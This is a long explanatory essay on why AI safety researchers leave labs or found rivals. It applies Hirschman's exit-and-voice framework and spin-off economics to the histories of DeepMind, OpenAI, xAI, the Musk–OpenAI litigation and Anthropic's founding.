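# Why safety-focused AI researchers found a separate company instead of arguing inside an existing one

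## The choice between arguing, leaving and founding a rival

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Some researchers at these labs believe such models could do great harm, through misuse or by acting in ways their makers never intended, and some of those researchers come to distrust how their employer handles the danger. The best-known example is the founders of Anthropic, who left OpenAI, the lab that later released ChatGPT, at the end of 2020 and set up a competitor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since defended that choice in public. Other people with similar worries have stayed and argued, left without founding a rival, or pressed the labs from outside.

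A senior researcher who expects her employer to release a powerful model before anyone has tested it properly has several options. She can argue inside the company by writing memos, objecting in meetings or declining to sign off on a release. A board seat or voting shares would also give her formal power, up to a vote to replace the chief executive. She can resign and join a rival whose practices she trusts more, or found her own lab, which means training models of the same dangerous kind. She can also found an organization that trains no frontier models, such as an institute that tests other companies' systems. Or she can go to the press, legislators or a regulator, with or without resigning first. Arguing first leaves her free to resign later, but she can seldom return to argue from within after resigning, and a public accusation tends to end private influence.

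### Who decides in a frontier lab

How far arguing will get her depends on who makes the decisions. The chief executive normally sets release dates and divides the lab's computing capacity between teams. The board can dismiss the chief executive, though its members get most of their information about the lab from the managers they oversee. Investors can have great influence even without a board seat, because they choose whether to fund the next model. If a larger company owns the lab, that company's executives can overrule everyone in it.

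People with scarce skills also have power in a lab. Few engineers know how to run a very large training job, and rivals are keen to hire them. Their power is mostly collective, because a lab can absorb one resignation, but losing a whole team can delay a model by months. A safety researcher has this power only to the extent that the lab needs her, or the colleagues who would leave with her, to build its products.

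A researcher who founds her own lab still depends on investors. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips running for weeks or months, in buildings with enough power to supply them, and the lab has to pay for this before the model earns anything. No group of researchers can cover that from savings, so they have to raise money from venture capital firms, wealthy individuals or the large technology companies that sell computing capacity, some of which build competing models themselves.

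Older industries had a milder form of the same problem. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) studies spin-offs, new firms founded by people who leave an existing firm in the same industry. It finds that founders in cars and semiconductors could rarely finance their own firms. They raised money from suppliers and customers, other people in the industry, relatives and, in semiconductors, venture capitalists. A founder who took this money could lose his company. Ransom Olds gave up control of Olds Motor Works to a wealthy businessman, Samuel Smith, to start making cars. He then clashed with Smith and his son over larger models and production defects, and lost his place in the firm in 1904, when it was at its peak.

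### Hirschman on exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman named the two basic options "exit" and "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation or no longer buying what it sells, while voice means trying to change it from within by arguing, protesting or voting. Hirschman asked how each could lead a declining organisation to repair itself, and he thought economists had focused too much on exit and political scientists too much on voice.

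Leaving (exit) and arguing from inside (voice) affect each other, and not always helpfully. A credible threat to leave strengthens voice, since managers listen harder to people they might lose. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats this as a bargaining problem. Exit causes losses, which an organisation's leaders can prevent by choosing a different policy. Voice also has drawbacks, but it gives members a share of what both sides gain by avoiding an exit. A threat to leave is therefore worth roughly as much as the leadership would lose from the departure. A researcher whom the lab can replace in a month has little to bargain with, however good her arguments are.

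When exit is too easy, people are less likely to use voice, which takes time and goodwill and may fail. Hirschman treated exit as almost effortless by comparison, unless loyalty held people back, so a person with a good alternative will often take it and never learn to argue effectively. Moving to a rival is easy in this sense for a sought-after AI researcher, but founding a company is not, which is one reason to treat the two separately.

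Hirschman's third point should most trouble anyone thinking of resigning over safety. The members who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they are the ones who would have fought hardest to restore it. He noticed that the Nigerian railways served their customers badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. The shippers who most needed good service had switched to lorries, which deprived the railways of their most forceful critics, and public money covered the missing revenue, so management felt little pressure to improve. The same could happen at a frontier lab if its most alarmed researchers resign while its sales hold up. The lab would have no new reason to change, and the remaining staff would be less worried on average.

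Hirschman argued that loyal members stay longer than they would if they decided dispassionately, and use the time to argue. But their arguments can lose force. He discussed the American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in the Johnson administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters and could discount their objections because they knew beforehand what they would be. The doubters' presence may even have reassured the others that the policy had survived criticism.

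### When a disagreement produces a new firm

Most of the people in Hirschman's book who leave go to something that already exists. The economists Klepper and Thompson tried to explain why some people found a competitor instead, but first they had to explain how serious disagreement can persist. As they described in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (2005), rational colleagues who start from the same assumptions, tell each other their conclusions and know how reliable each of them is should end up agreeing.

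Their 2009 model, whose journal version followed in 2010, avoids this problem by assuming that one manager is better informed than the others, who don't know it. A firm must choose a strategy *x* as close as it can to an unknown best strategy *θ*. Its value is *A* − (*θ* − *x*)², so small errors reduce it slightly and large ones reduce it a great deal. Each period, every manager receives a noisy signal about *θ* and honestly reports what she believes. The ordinary managers give all the signals equal weight, while the well-informed one rightly gives her own signals more. The firm then adopts an average of all the managers' preferred strategies, weighted by their influence.

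If Δ is the gap between a researcher's preferred strategy and the firm's choice, she estimates that staying loses Δ² in value. She leaves as soon as Δ² reaches *k*, the cost of organising a new firm.

In an invented example, the strategy is the number of months a lab tests a model before release. The researcher thinks six is right, her colleagues think two, and she has a quarter of the weight in the decision, so the lab tests for three months. That is three months less than she wants, and her loss is the square of the gap, or 9. If founding a firm would mean a loss of only 5, she leaves. If she had half the weight, the lab would test for four months, her loss would be 4, and she would stay. In this model, more influence inside the firm makes her less ready to leave, and if she makes every decision herself, no spin-off ever forms.

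The rule favors leaving somewhat too early. When Δ² exactly equals *k*, waiting is still the better choice, because the next round of evidence might close the gap and she can always leave later. Klepper and Thompson acknowledge this but leave out the value of waiting to keep the mathematics manageable.

Several predictions follow, and the two economists compared them with studies of a dozen or so industries:

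- Spin-offs should be rare in very young firms, where nobody has yet seen enough to quarrel over, then become more common, then rarer again as evidence pulls everyone towards the same answer. In cars, lasers, semiconductors and law firms the rate did climb until the parent firm was about 14 years old, and it tended to fall afterwards. Disk drives and tyres did not fit.
- A takeover, or a chief executive from outside, should set off departures, since it cuts the influence of existing managers or reopens the question of what the firm ought to do. In cars, biotechnology, lasers and semiconductors, spin-offs were more frequent around the time that a company from another industry bought the parent.
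- Better firms should produce more spin-offs, and better ones, because the same unusually well-informed person improves the parent before she leaves and the new firm afterwards. Most of the industries bear this out, although in lasers the quality of parent and offspring did not go together.

*Disagreements, spinoffs, and the evolution of Detroit* (Klepper, 2007) attributes the American car industry's concentration around Detroit to disagreements that led employees to found their own firms. It uses data on the origin, location and years of production of every firm that entered the industry between 1895 and 1966.

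The history of the semiconductor company Fairchild shows how disputes over management can lead people to found rivals, and how outside funding can contribute to new disputes. In 1957, eight senior employees left Shockley, an earlier firm, after a dispute over strategy and management. They founded Fairchild with backing from a defence contractor, which later used its right to buy them out. Fairchild became a leader in integrated circuits, but its head of research, Gordon Moore, did not see their full potential, and in 1961 two groups left to pursue them elsewhere. In 1968 Moore himself left with Robert Noyce, who ran the firm, to found Intel. Both were frustrated with the distant owner and with Fairchild's failure to bring new products to market. Fairchild produced 24 spin-offs in all.

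The evidence on why people leave is fairly good. Eight of the nine leading car spin-offs that Klepper and Thompson examined arose from disputes inside the parent company. But the case histories rely partly on the founders' own testimony, and because they cover prominent firms, they mostly omit dissidents who left and failed.

The evidence on whether the people who leave are right is much weaker. Spin-offs outperform most other new firms, but the economists who modelled this concede that the result is "virtually built into the model", because they assumed a dissident with superior information. Other economists explain the same success by what employees learn at good firms before they go. Some models of spin-offs instead assume that everyone trusts their own information too much. To a researcher, having better evidence feels the same as overrating her evidence. In either case she sees colleagues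 who fail to grasp the point, and she reaches the threshold for leaving.

A second mismatch is that the managers in Klepper and Thompson's model all want the highest value for the firm and disagree only about how to get it. A dispute about AI safety may be like this if the two sides disagree only about how likely an AI model is to cause harm. But they may also disagree about aims, such as how much risk to other people is acceptable for how much speed. More evidence will not settle a disagreement about aims, so Klepper and Thompson's prediction that disputes fade with time may not hold. They note that the prediction also fails if the right strategy keeps changing, and in AI it changes constantly.

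Thompson and Chen's later paper, *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, relaxes the assumption that dissidents are always the innovators. It points out that many spin-offs were founded to continue old ideas that the parent was abandoning, and its model allows for both kinds of spin-off. Researchers who resign because they think a lab has drifted from its founding purpose would be continuing an old idea.

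### Risks to people outside both companies

In the model, *k* is the founder's cost of starting the firm. The decision to leave doesn't account for any harm the new firm might do to others. Klepper and Thompson say they ignore even the competition between a spin-off and its parent. When they discuss policy, they expect the wider effects to be good, because other firms copy the newcomer's ideas and a market with many decision-makers makes up for the blind spots of each. They suggest that lawmakers might restrict agreements that stop employees from joining or founding competitors. This view is reasonable for hand-held laser scanners, which one of their spin-offs made.

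Hirschman observed that nobody can fully exit from an organisation whose output affects everyone. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among the graduates of the public one. Similarly, a researcher who resigns from a lab is still exposed to whatever the lab releases, as is everyone who never worked there. His argument does not cover someone who leaves and then starts producing the same hazard.

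Competition can push labs to test their models less than they would like. Suppose two labs have comparable models almost ready, and each would gladly spend three more months on testing if the other did too. Neither can be sure what the other will do, and the one that waits alone may lose customers and perhaps its next round of funding. So both have a reason to shorten the tests, even if both think the result is worse. People in the field call this a race to the bottom, in which companies cut safety because each fears that a less careful rival will get ahead. A third lab, however conscientious, gives the first two another competitor to fear and bids for the same chips and staff.

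A careful new lab can make the release of a dangerous model less likely only by changing what the other labs do, for instance by taking their customers, setting an example they copy, or giving governments grounds to regulate them all. If each lab independently has a 90% chance of holding back a dangerous model, the chance that all of them hold back is 81% with two labs and about 73% with three. If the third lab is certain to hold back, the chance is still only 81%, because the other two are as likely to release one as they were before.

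## Two answers to distrust of Google: DeepMind and OpenAI

OpenAI, the company that Anthropic's founders left, was itself founded in 2015 out of distrust of Google. Its founders feared that Google would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task, and would then control it alone. The founders of DeepMind, a London AGI lab owned by Google, had much the same worry, but they stayed at the company and spent seven years negotiating for legal limits on what Google could do with their work.

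Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, put about $8 million into DeepMind in 2013. He has said he did so to monitor progress in AI. Two years later he co-founded OpenAI to compete with DeepMind.

### The terms of DeepMind's sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010 without a product, and had trouble raising money from investors who asked what it would be. Google, which could afford to fund years of research, bought the company in January 2014 for roughly $600 million. According to the feature article *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, under which DeepMind would operate as a separate entity from Google.

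Suleyman has said that he and Hassabis avoided negotiating over the price because Google might have thought they planned to take the money and leave. They asked about research budgets instead. According to The Times of India's *When Mustafa Suleyman used his ‘poker experience’ to negotiate price*, they also wanted an independent oversight board of scientists, philosophers and respected public figures. Suleyman's account is flattering to him, but Google did agree to an ethics board. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported the agreement on the day that news of the purchase broke. DeepMind's founders also said that the terms barred any military or intelligence use of their technology. Journalists later described a further contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which the ethics board would control any AGI that DeepMind built.

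If those reports are right, Google agreed in advance to give up any AGI that DeepMind built, potentially the most valuable thing its subsidiary could make. But the concession was easy in 2014 because few people in the industry expected AGI soon. As described, the agreement also left Google free to use the more ordinary models that DeepMind would build along the way. Neither side has published the contract, so outsiders cannot check how it defined AGI or what DeepMind could have done if Google had ignored its terms.

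DeepMind would not say who sat on the ethics board, what it discussed or whether it had met. The Guardian asked several times and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis told a press conference that the company had convened the board and that its discussions were confidential. Later accounts describe one meeting with outside advisers, held at SpaceX headquarters in August 2015. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, both attended, and by the end of 2015 both were backing OpenAI. A secret board can still restrain a company if it has a veto, but it can't reassure people who aren't on it, and this one does not seem to have reassured Musk or Hoffman even though theyattended a meeting.

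### How the talks with Google ended

In 2015 Google reorganised itself into a holding company, Alphabet, with several subsidiaries, and Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become one of them. People familiar with the talks say Alphabet's executives, including finance chief Ruth Porat, opposed this because they thought AI was too strategically important to let go. The self-driving car unit, Waymo, did become a separate company, but it could expect many customers, while DeepMind's only customer was Google.

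Hassabis kept trying, and at a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, he and other leaders told employees that they planned to break away from Google. The options they put to Google included a partial separation and a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups, according to Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

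Money explains much of this. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019. Over the five years to 2024, it had more than $7.8 billion in revenue, all from other parts of Alphabet, and spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital on operating expenses. By Gehlbach's reasoning, DeepMind's leaders had bargaining power, because Google would have lost a great deal if Hassabis and his best researchers had resigned. But they had already sold the company, so they would have had to leave its code and models behind and raise a fortune to start again. Google also had a reasonable objection to letting DeepMind go, since an independent DeepMind would still have needed Google's money, but Google would have lost its say over how to spend it.

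After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google wanted competing products quickly. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind, and put Hassabis in charge. By staying, Hassabis gained far more say over AI at Google, though he never got the separate institution he had asked for. But Pichai can replace him, and his successor may not share his concerns.

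Most of the detail about these talks comes from former employees who spoke anonymously, some as late as 2025. That year, Google responded that DeepMind had looked for the best structure to achieve its goals, and that this structure naturally changed over time.

The limits on military use lasted longer, at least in public. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published company-wide principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed both pledges in February 2025. Hassabis, who had made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind in 2014, co-wrote the post that accompanied the change. It cited a global competition for leadership in AI, and argued that democracies should win it and that companies and governments should work together to support national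 security.

Staff who still wanted such a ban now had to campaign for it. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes trying in 2026 to stop Google from selling cloud services to agencies within the US Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed at least two people that January. The campaign soon widened to military AI, because the Pentagon had begun pressing AI companies for deals without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A binding version of the 2014 terms would have banned these uses of DeepMind's own technology before anyone had to resign over them.

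### Why OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the litigation made many of the founders' early emails public. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a large project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit and whose staff would earn what people make at successful start-ups. Founders of later labs have similarly reasoned that the technology is coming regardless, so more careful people should build it.

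A month later Altman sent Musk a plan for running the lab. Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. The researchers could still become rich, but through shares in Y Combinator, so their wealth would not depend on what they built. Musk agreed to all of it. He feared DeepMind partly because he feared Hassabis. In 2016 he emailed OpenAI's leaders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that he thought it wanted "one mind to rule the world".

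OpenAI made its case for trust when it publicly announced the new lab in December 2015. It said that it owed nobody a financial return, so its researchers would be free to work on whatever was most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not pay out profits to the people who control it, so outsiders have one less reason to suspect those people's motives.

Some researchers found this convincing. Several of OpenAI's early staff came from DeepMind, and former colleagues say some of them thought a nonprofit was a safer place to develop AI than Alphabet. The same colleagues say the recruits reproduced some of DeepMind's plans at OpenAI, which OpenAI disputes. Around the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to everyone OpenAI had hired, and asked whether he could raise their pay.

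The nonprofit form protected better against greed than against the wish for power. Altman's plan left the hardest decisions about AGI to five people the public had not chosen and could not remove. The lab also promised less openness than its name implied. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led its research, wrote to the others that it would make sense to become less open as they came closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed with that too.

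### The fight over control of OpenAI

By 2017 the founders had concluded that competing with Google would cost billions of dollars a year, far more than they were receiving in donations. Musk gave $38 million in OpenAI's first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The founders began discussing a for-profit company that could raise money from investors, and OpenAI says that Musk wanted to own most of the shares, control the board at the start and be chief executive. In an email that September, he wrote that he would "unequivocally" have initial control, but that this would change quickly as the board grew.

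A week later Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, sent Musk and Altman a letter. They told Musk that his structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. He had said he didn't want that, but the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that it would be a bad idea to guard against one under Hassabis by making one possible under Musk. They were also wary of Altman, because they could not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive and his stated reasons kept changing.

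Musk replied that he had had enough. They could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Altman said he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

Brockman's private notes from that autumn suggest that the commitment was shaky. He was reluctant to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were setting up a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, which covers the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to a jury. OpenAI has said that Musk quoted the notes out of context. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also pointed to evidence that Musk had considered such a conversion himself when she declined to block OpenAI's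 conversion to a for-profit in March 2025, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

Early in 2018 Musk argued that OpenAI's only chance of matching Google was to attach itself to Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board that February. Both sides thought OpenAI needed far more money and probably a for-profit company to raise it, but they disagreed over who would be in charge, so Klepper and Thompson's account of departures over strategy fits this one poorly. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took a large investment from Microsoft.

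### xAI and the lawsuit

Musk founded his own lab, xAI, in 2023 and presented it as a more truthful and therefore safer alternative to OpenAI and Google. He registered the company in March, the same month he signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. By May 2024, xAI had dropped that status and Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose.

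Musk withdrew that first suit and filed another in federal court. The complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims. On the eve of the trial he dropped his fraud claims and proceeded with two of the 26, seeking up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, Fortune (2026) reported. He claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, a legal duty to use gifts for the purpose donors intended, and that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had no conditions attached and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026).

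The trial in Oakland, California, included 11 days of testimony and arguments, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. On 18 May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, but the jurors found that he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

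So no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promise. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, notes that the verdict form required jurors to skip the remaining questions on a claim once they found it had been filed too late. They therefore never decided what OpenAI owed its donors or whether Microsoft had helped it violate those obligations, although Gonzalez Rogers had found "considerable evidence" in January that Microsoft knew of wrongdoing. She had written in 2025 that whether a charitable trust existed at all "remains a toss-up".

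Musk said he would appeal. DW reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested this might be difficult, because the deadline for suing depended on a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its answer. Other claims in the case are still open, so Musk also needed a separate final judgment on the two he had lost to appeal immediately. He asked for one the day after the verdict, but the judge had not granted it by August.

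In the remaining claims, Musk and xAI, as competitors of OpenAI, accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of breaking competition law by discouraging investors from funding rivals and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. Gonzalez Rogers has doubted these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but she has not dismissed them. OpenAI has brought counterclaims. MLex (2026) reported that in July she appointed another federal judge to mediate.

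Musk's companies have fought OpenAI in other lawsuits. One, over ChatGPT's place on Apple's iPhones, is due for trial in Texas on 15 March 2027 (Infobae, *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk*, 2026). Apple was originally a co-defendant but settled in September. In another, xAI accused OpenAI of inducing one of its engineers to steal trade secrets. A San Francisco judge dismissed that case in June 2026 (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), and xAI is appealing (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

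At the Oakland trial, OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow down a rival. Musk denied it, but The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* said the timing of his filings did little to help him. His complaint about the nonprofit could be correct whatever his motives. But the owner of a competing lab, now merged into SpaceX, is poorly suited to enforce a promise to the public, and Musk was the only major donor to take OpenAI to trial over it.

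### What each strategy secured

OpenAI's founders ended up with stronger legal protection than DeepMind's. Before OpenAI restructured again in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, negotiated conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the for-profit company's directors and received about a quarter of its shares. No public official could impose conditions on Alphabet when it ended its talks with DeepMind's founders.

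| Safeguard | How long it lasted | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | Promised in 2014; by 2021 the board reviewing its work consisted mostly of Google executives | Google, unless DeepMind could enforce an unpublished contract |
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | 2018 to 2025 | Google |
| A separate legal structure for DeepMind | Never agreed; talks ended in 2021 | Alphabet |
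| OpenAI as a nonprofit without a for-profit arm | 2015 to 2019 | OpenAI's board |
| Control of OpenAI by its nonprofit | Since 2015, in changing forms | OpenAI's board, under the supervision of two attorneys general |
| xAI's status as a public benefit corporation | 2023 to 2024 at the latest | xAI's owners |

In most of these cases, the organisation that made the promise could also withdraw it. The promises held while they were easy to keep and failed when the organisation needed more money or faced a stronger competitor. Founding a new lab does not change this by itself. At OpenAI, charity law helped by giving someone outside the lab a say, but it protected the nonprofit's formal control better than its original way of working.

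Founding OpenAI mostly shifted the problem of trust from Google to OpenAI's own leaders. In 2015 the founders were asking whether Google and Hassabis would use AGI well, and by September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman were asking the same about Musk and Altman. OpenAI began without shareholders, which removed one motive for misusing the technology, but it soon needed investors to pay for computing. It did achieve one of its founders' aims, since Google no longer leads the field alone. People who mainly fear a monopoly can count that as a success, but those who fear a race will not.

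The two strategies also interfered with each other. OpenAI's success with ChatGPT gave Google a reason to fold DeepMind into its product business, and OpenAI then justified its own restructuring by citing the need to compete with Google DeepMind. Other factors contributed in both cases. Alphabet had rejected DeepMind's bid for independence more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and might well have merged its labs anyway.

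Around 2019, according to people familiar with the episode, an OpenAI executive had dinner with Hassabis in Silicon Valley and proposed a way to limit the rivalry between their labs. If either lab came close to AGI, it would tell the other, and the two teams would then work together. OpenAI had made a similar offer to the world at large in its 2018 charter. It wanted to make sure that neither lab cut corners on safety, but Hassabis preferred to continue alone.

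## How Anthropic's founders came to leave OpenAI

At an OpenAI staff meeting in December 2020, Dario Amodei announced that he and six colleagues were resigning to start a lab focused on safety. He was vice president of research and had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. The six included his sister Daniela, who managed several technical teams, and Jack Clark, who ran policy. By then Dario had been at odds with Greg Brockman for about three years, and with Sam Altman, the chief executive, for almost as long.

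Outsiders know about these quarrels mainly from reporters. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal based an article, which To Vima republished in 2026, on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for a book and an article in The Atlantic, and obtained internal emails and chat logs. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, by 龙, and 凤凰网's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026) summarise Roose's article in Chinese. The New Yorker drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario took at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. The founders have also told their own story, though years later and with a company to promote. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, when these articles appeared, so both sides had reason to care how the split looked.

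### The first disputes, 2016 and 2017

In early 2016 Dario worked at Google and shared a house in San Francisco with Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky ran a philanthropy associated with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and that took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Brockman knew Daniela from the payments company Stripe and often visited. One day he argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans. Dario and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the most dramatic predictions, and Dario thought the government should hear first about sensitive matters such as how fast AI was progressing.

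Brockman took this to mean that they didn't want the public to know. He later saw the conversation as an example of the basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindsight may have made it look more important than it was, since Dario joined OpenAI by the middle of that year and the two men stayed up late together training AI agents to play video games.

In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to list every employee and their important contributions. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, including one who later co-founded Anthropic. According to To Vima, Dario thought the firings were needlessly cruel. They lowered his opinion of Brockman and Sutskever as managers, though they had nothing to do with the dangers of AI.

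That autumn he hired Page Hedley to advise on ethics and policy. Hedley suggested to OpenAI's leaders that the lab could coordinate between AI companies, and later between those companies and the US government, as a step towards international control of advanced AI. Brockman saw a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Dario asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to destabilise the world order. Dario thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

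Accounts of this "countries plan" differ on how it arose and ended. Roose's sources attribute it to both Brockman and Sutskever. According to 凤凰网's summary of their account, it began as an international consortium to share AGI's benefits and manage its risks, then became a bidding contest among states for early use. The two men reportedly reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI from any private company, so OpenAI might as well get paid for it while it needed the money. Clark described the plan to The New Yorker as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every country has to pay because not paying becomes "kind of dangerous". The magazine found that executives liked the idea and dropped it only after employees talked of resigning, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. In Roose's version, Microsoft's investment made the plan unnecessary.

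OpenAI has called The New Yorker's description "ridiculous". It says people discussed, at a high level, ways to encourage cooperation between nations. It also told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

The best evidence against that denial is an email Dario sent to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives in December 2017. According to 龙, he warned that the plan would intensify an arms race, could lead to human rights abuses and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He is unlikely to have written this about a vague idea for cooperation, although the email can't show how close anyone came to acting on the plan. It also shows that he objected on safety grounds three years before he had a rival company to promote.

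Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* reports that Hedley believed Altman cared more about losing staff than about the risk of a war between great powers. This is Hedley's guess at Altman's motives, but employees who shared it would have concluded that Altman listened to threats to leave more than to arguments.

### Conflicting promises and the language models

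Musk left the board in early 2018. Altman and Dario agreed that the staff had lost confidence in Brockman and Sutskever because of the layoffs, and Dario said he would stay if Altman promised that neither of them would be in charge. Altman promised, but at a meeting about reporting lines soon afterward, Dario learned from Brockman that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if he did a bad job.

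Dario had wanted assurance that these two men would not have final authority, but the second promise gave them that authority. Altman could still have defended both promises, since a person can have the power to fire a chief executive without running the lab.

The next fight was over the GPT series, which grew out of research by Alec Radford. Dario, the research director, had argued in a 26-page internal paper in 2017, "Big Blob of Compute", that a machine's intelligence depends mainly on scale. Brockman wanted to work on the language models, and Dario refused. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Dario. Daniela, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. At a staff meeting, Dario listed the reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified to be used in his bosses' quarrel. Altman and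 Brockman reluctantly gave way.

Hagey reports no argument about safety on either side of this fight, but Dario's group did see a connection between safety and building larger models. In a recorded conversation that Anthropic published, its founders recall that the scaling work happened inside the safety team Dario had started at OpenAI. The team wanted to train models using people's judgments of the models' answers, and small models were not intelligent enough for the method to work. Whoever controlled the language models would therefore control both the safety research and how fast OpenAI's most capable systems improved.

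Dario also cared about getting credit. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Dario got angry when he learned that the slides were for a meeting with Barack Obama that he hadn't been invited to. He complained that Altman played down his role, and he was annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's new charter on a podcast when Dario had contributed more to it.

### The charter and the Microsoft deal

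OpenAI published that charter in spring 2018. Clark (2018) included it in his testimony to a congressional committee on 18 April and described it as recent.

In its charter, OpenAI accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and warned that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as what a typical trigger might be. People usually call this promise the merge-and-assist clause.

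Suppose another lab that OpenAI trusts has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Under the clause, OpenAI would stop competing with that lab and offer it researchers and computing power. The leading lab would then have one less reason to shorten its safety tests.

However, OpenAI kept the power to decide whether it had to help a rival. Its leaders would judge whether the rival shared their values and how close it was to building AGI, and they left the details to case-by-case agreements. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, because policy work and safety advocacy "alone would be insufficient". That commitment made it unlikely that OpenAI would often find a rival it ought to help.

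Dario had pushed for the clause, and his notes show that protecting it was his main safety demand when OpenAI negotiated with Microsoft in 2019, Tech Brew reported. That year, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, which limited investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. According to the notes, Dario discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had gained the power to veto any such merger.

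In Roose's account, Dario had wanted to deny Microsoft any right to block a future takeover of OpenAI, since a takeover was the most likely way to carry out the clause. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused, but Dario suspected that Altman had never proposed the term to Microsoft, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI技術險賣給中俄！OpenAI黑歷史曝光 阿莫戴出走催生Anthropic*. Altman's explanation is plausible, because a company that invests $1 billion would object to letting its partner be handed to a competitor. The charge of lying rests on Dario's inference. But if Microsoft did get a veto, it weakened the clause whether or not Altman had argued for the term.

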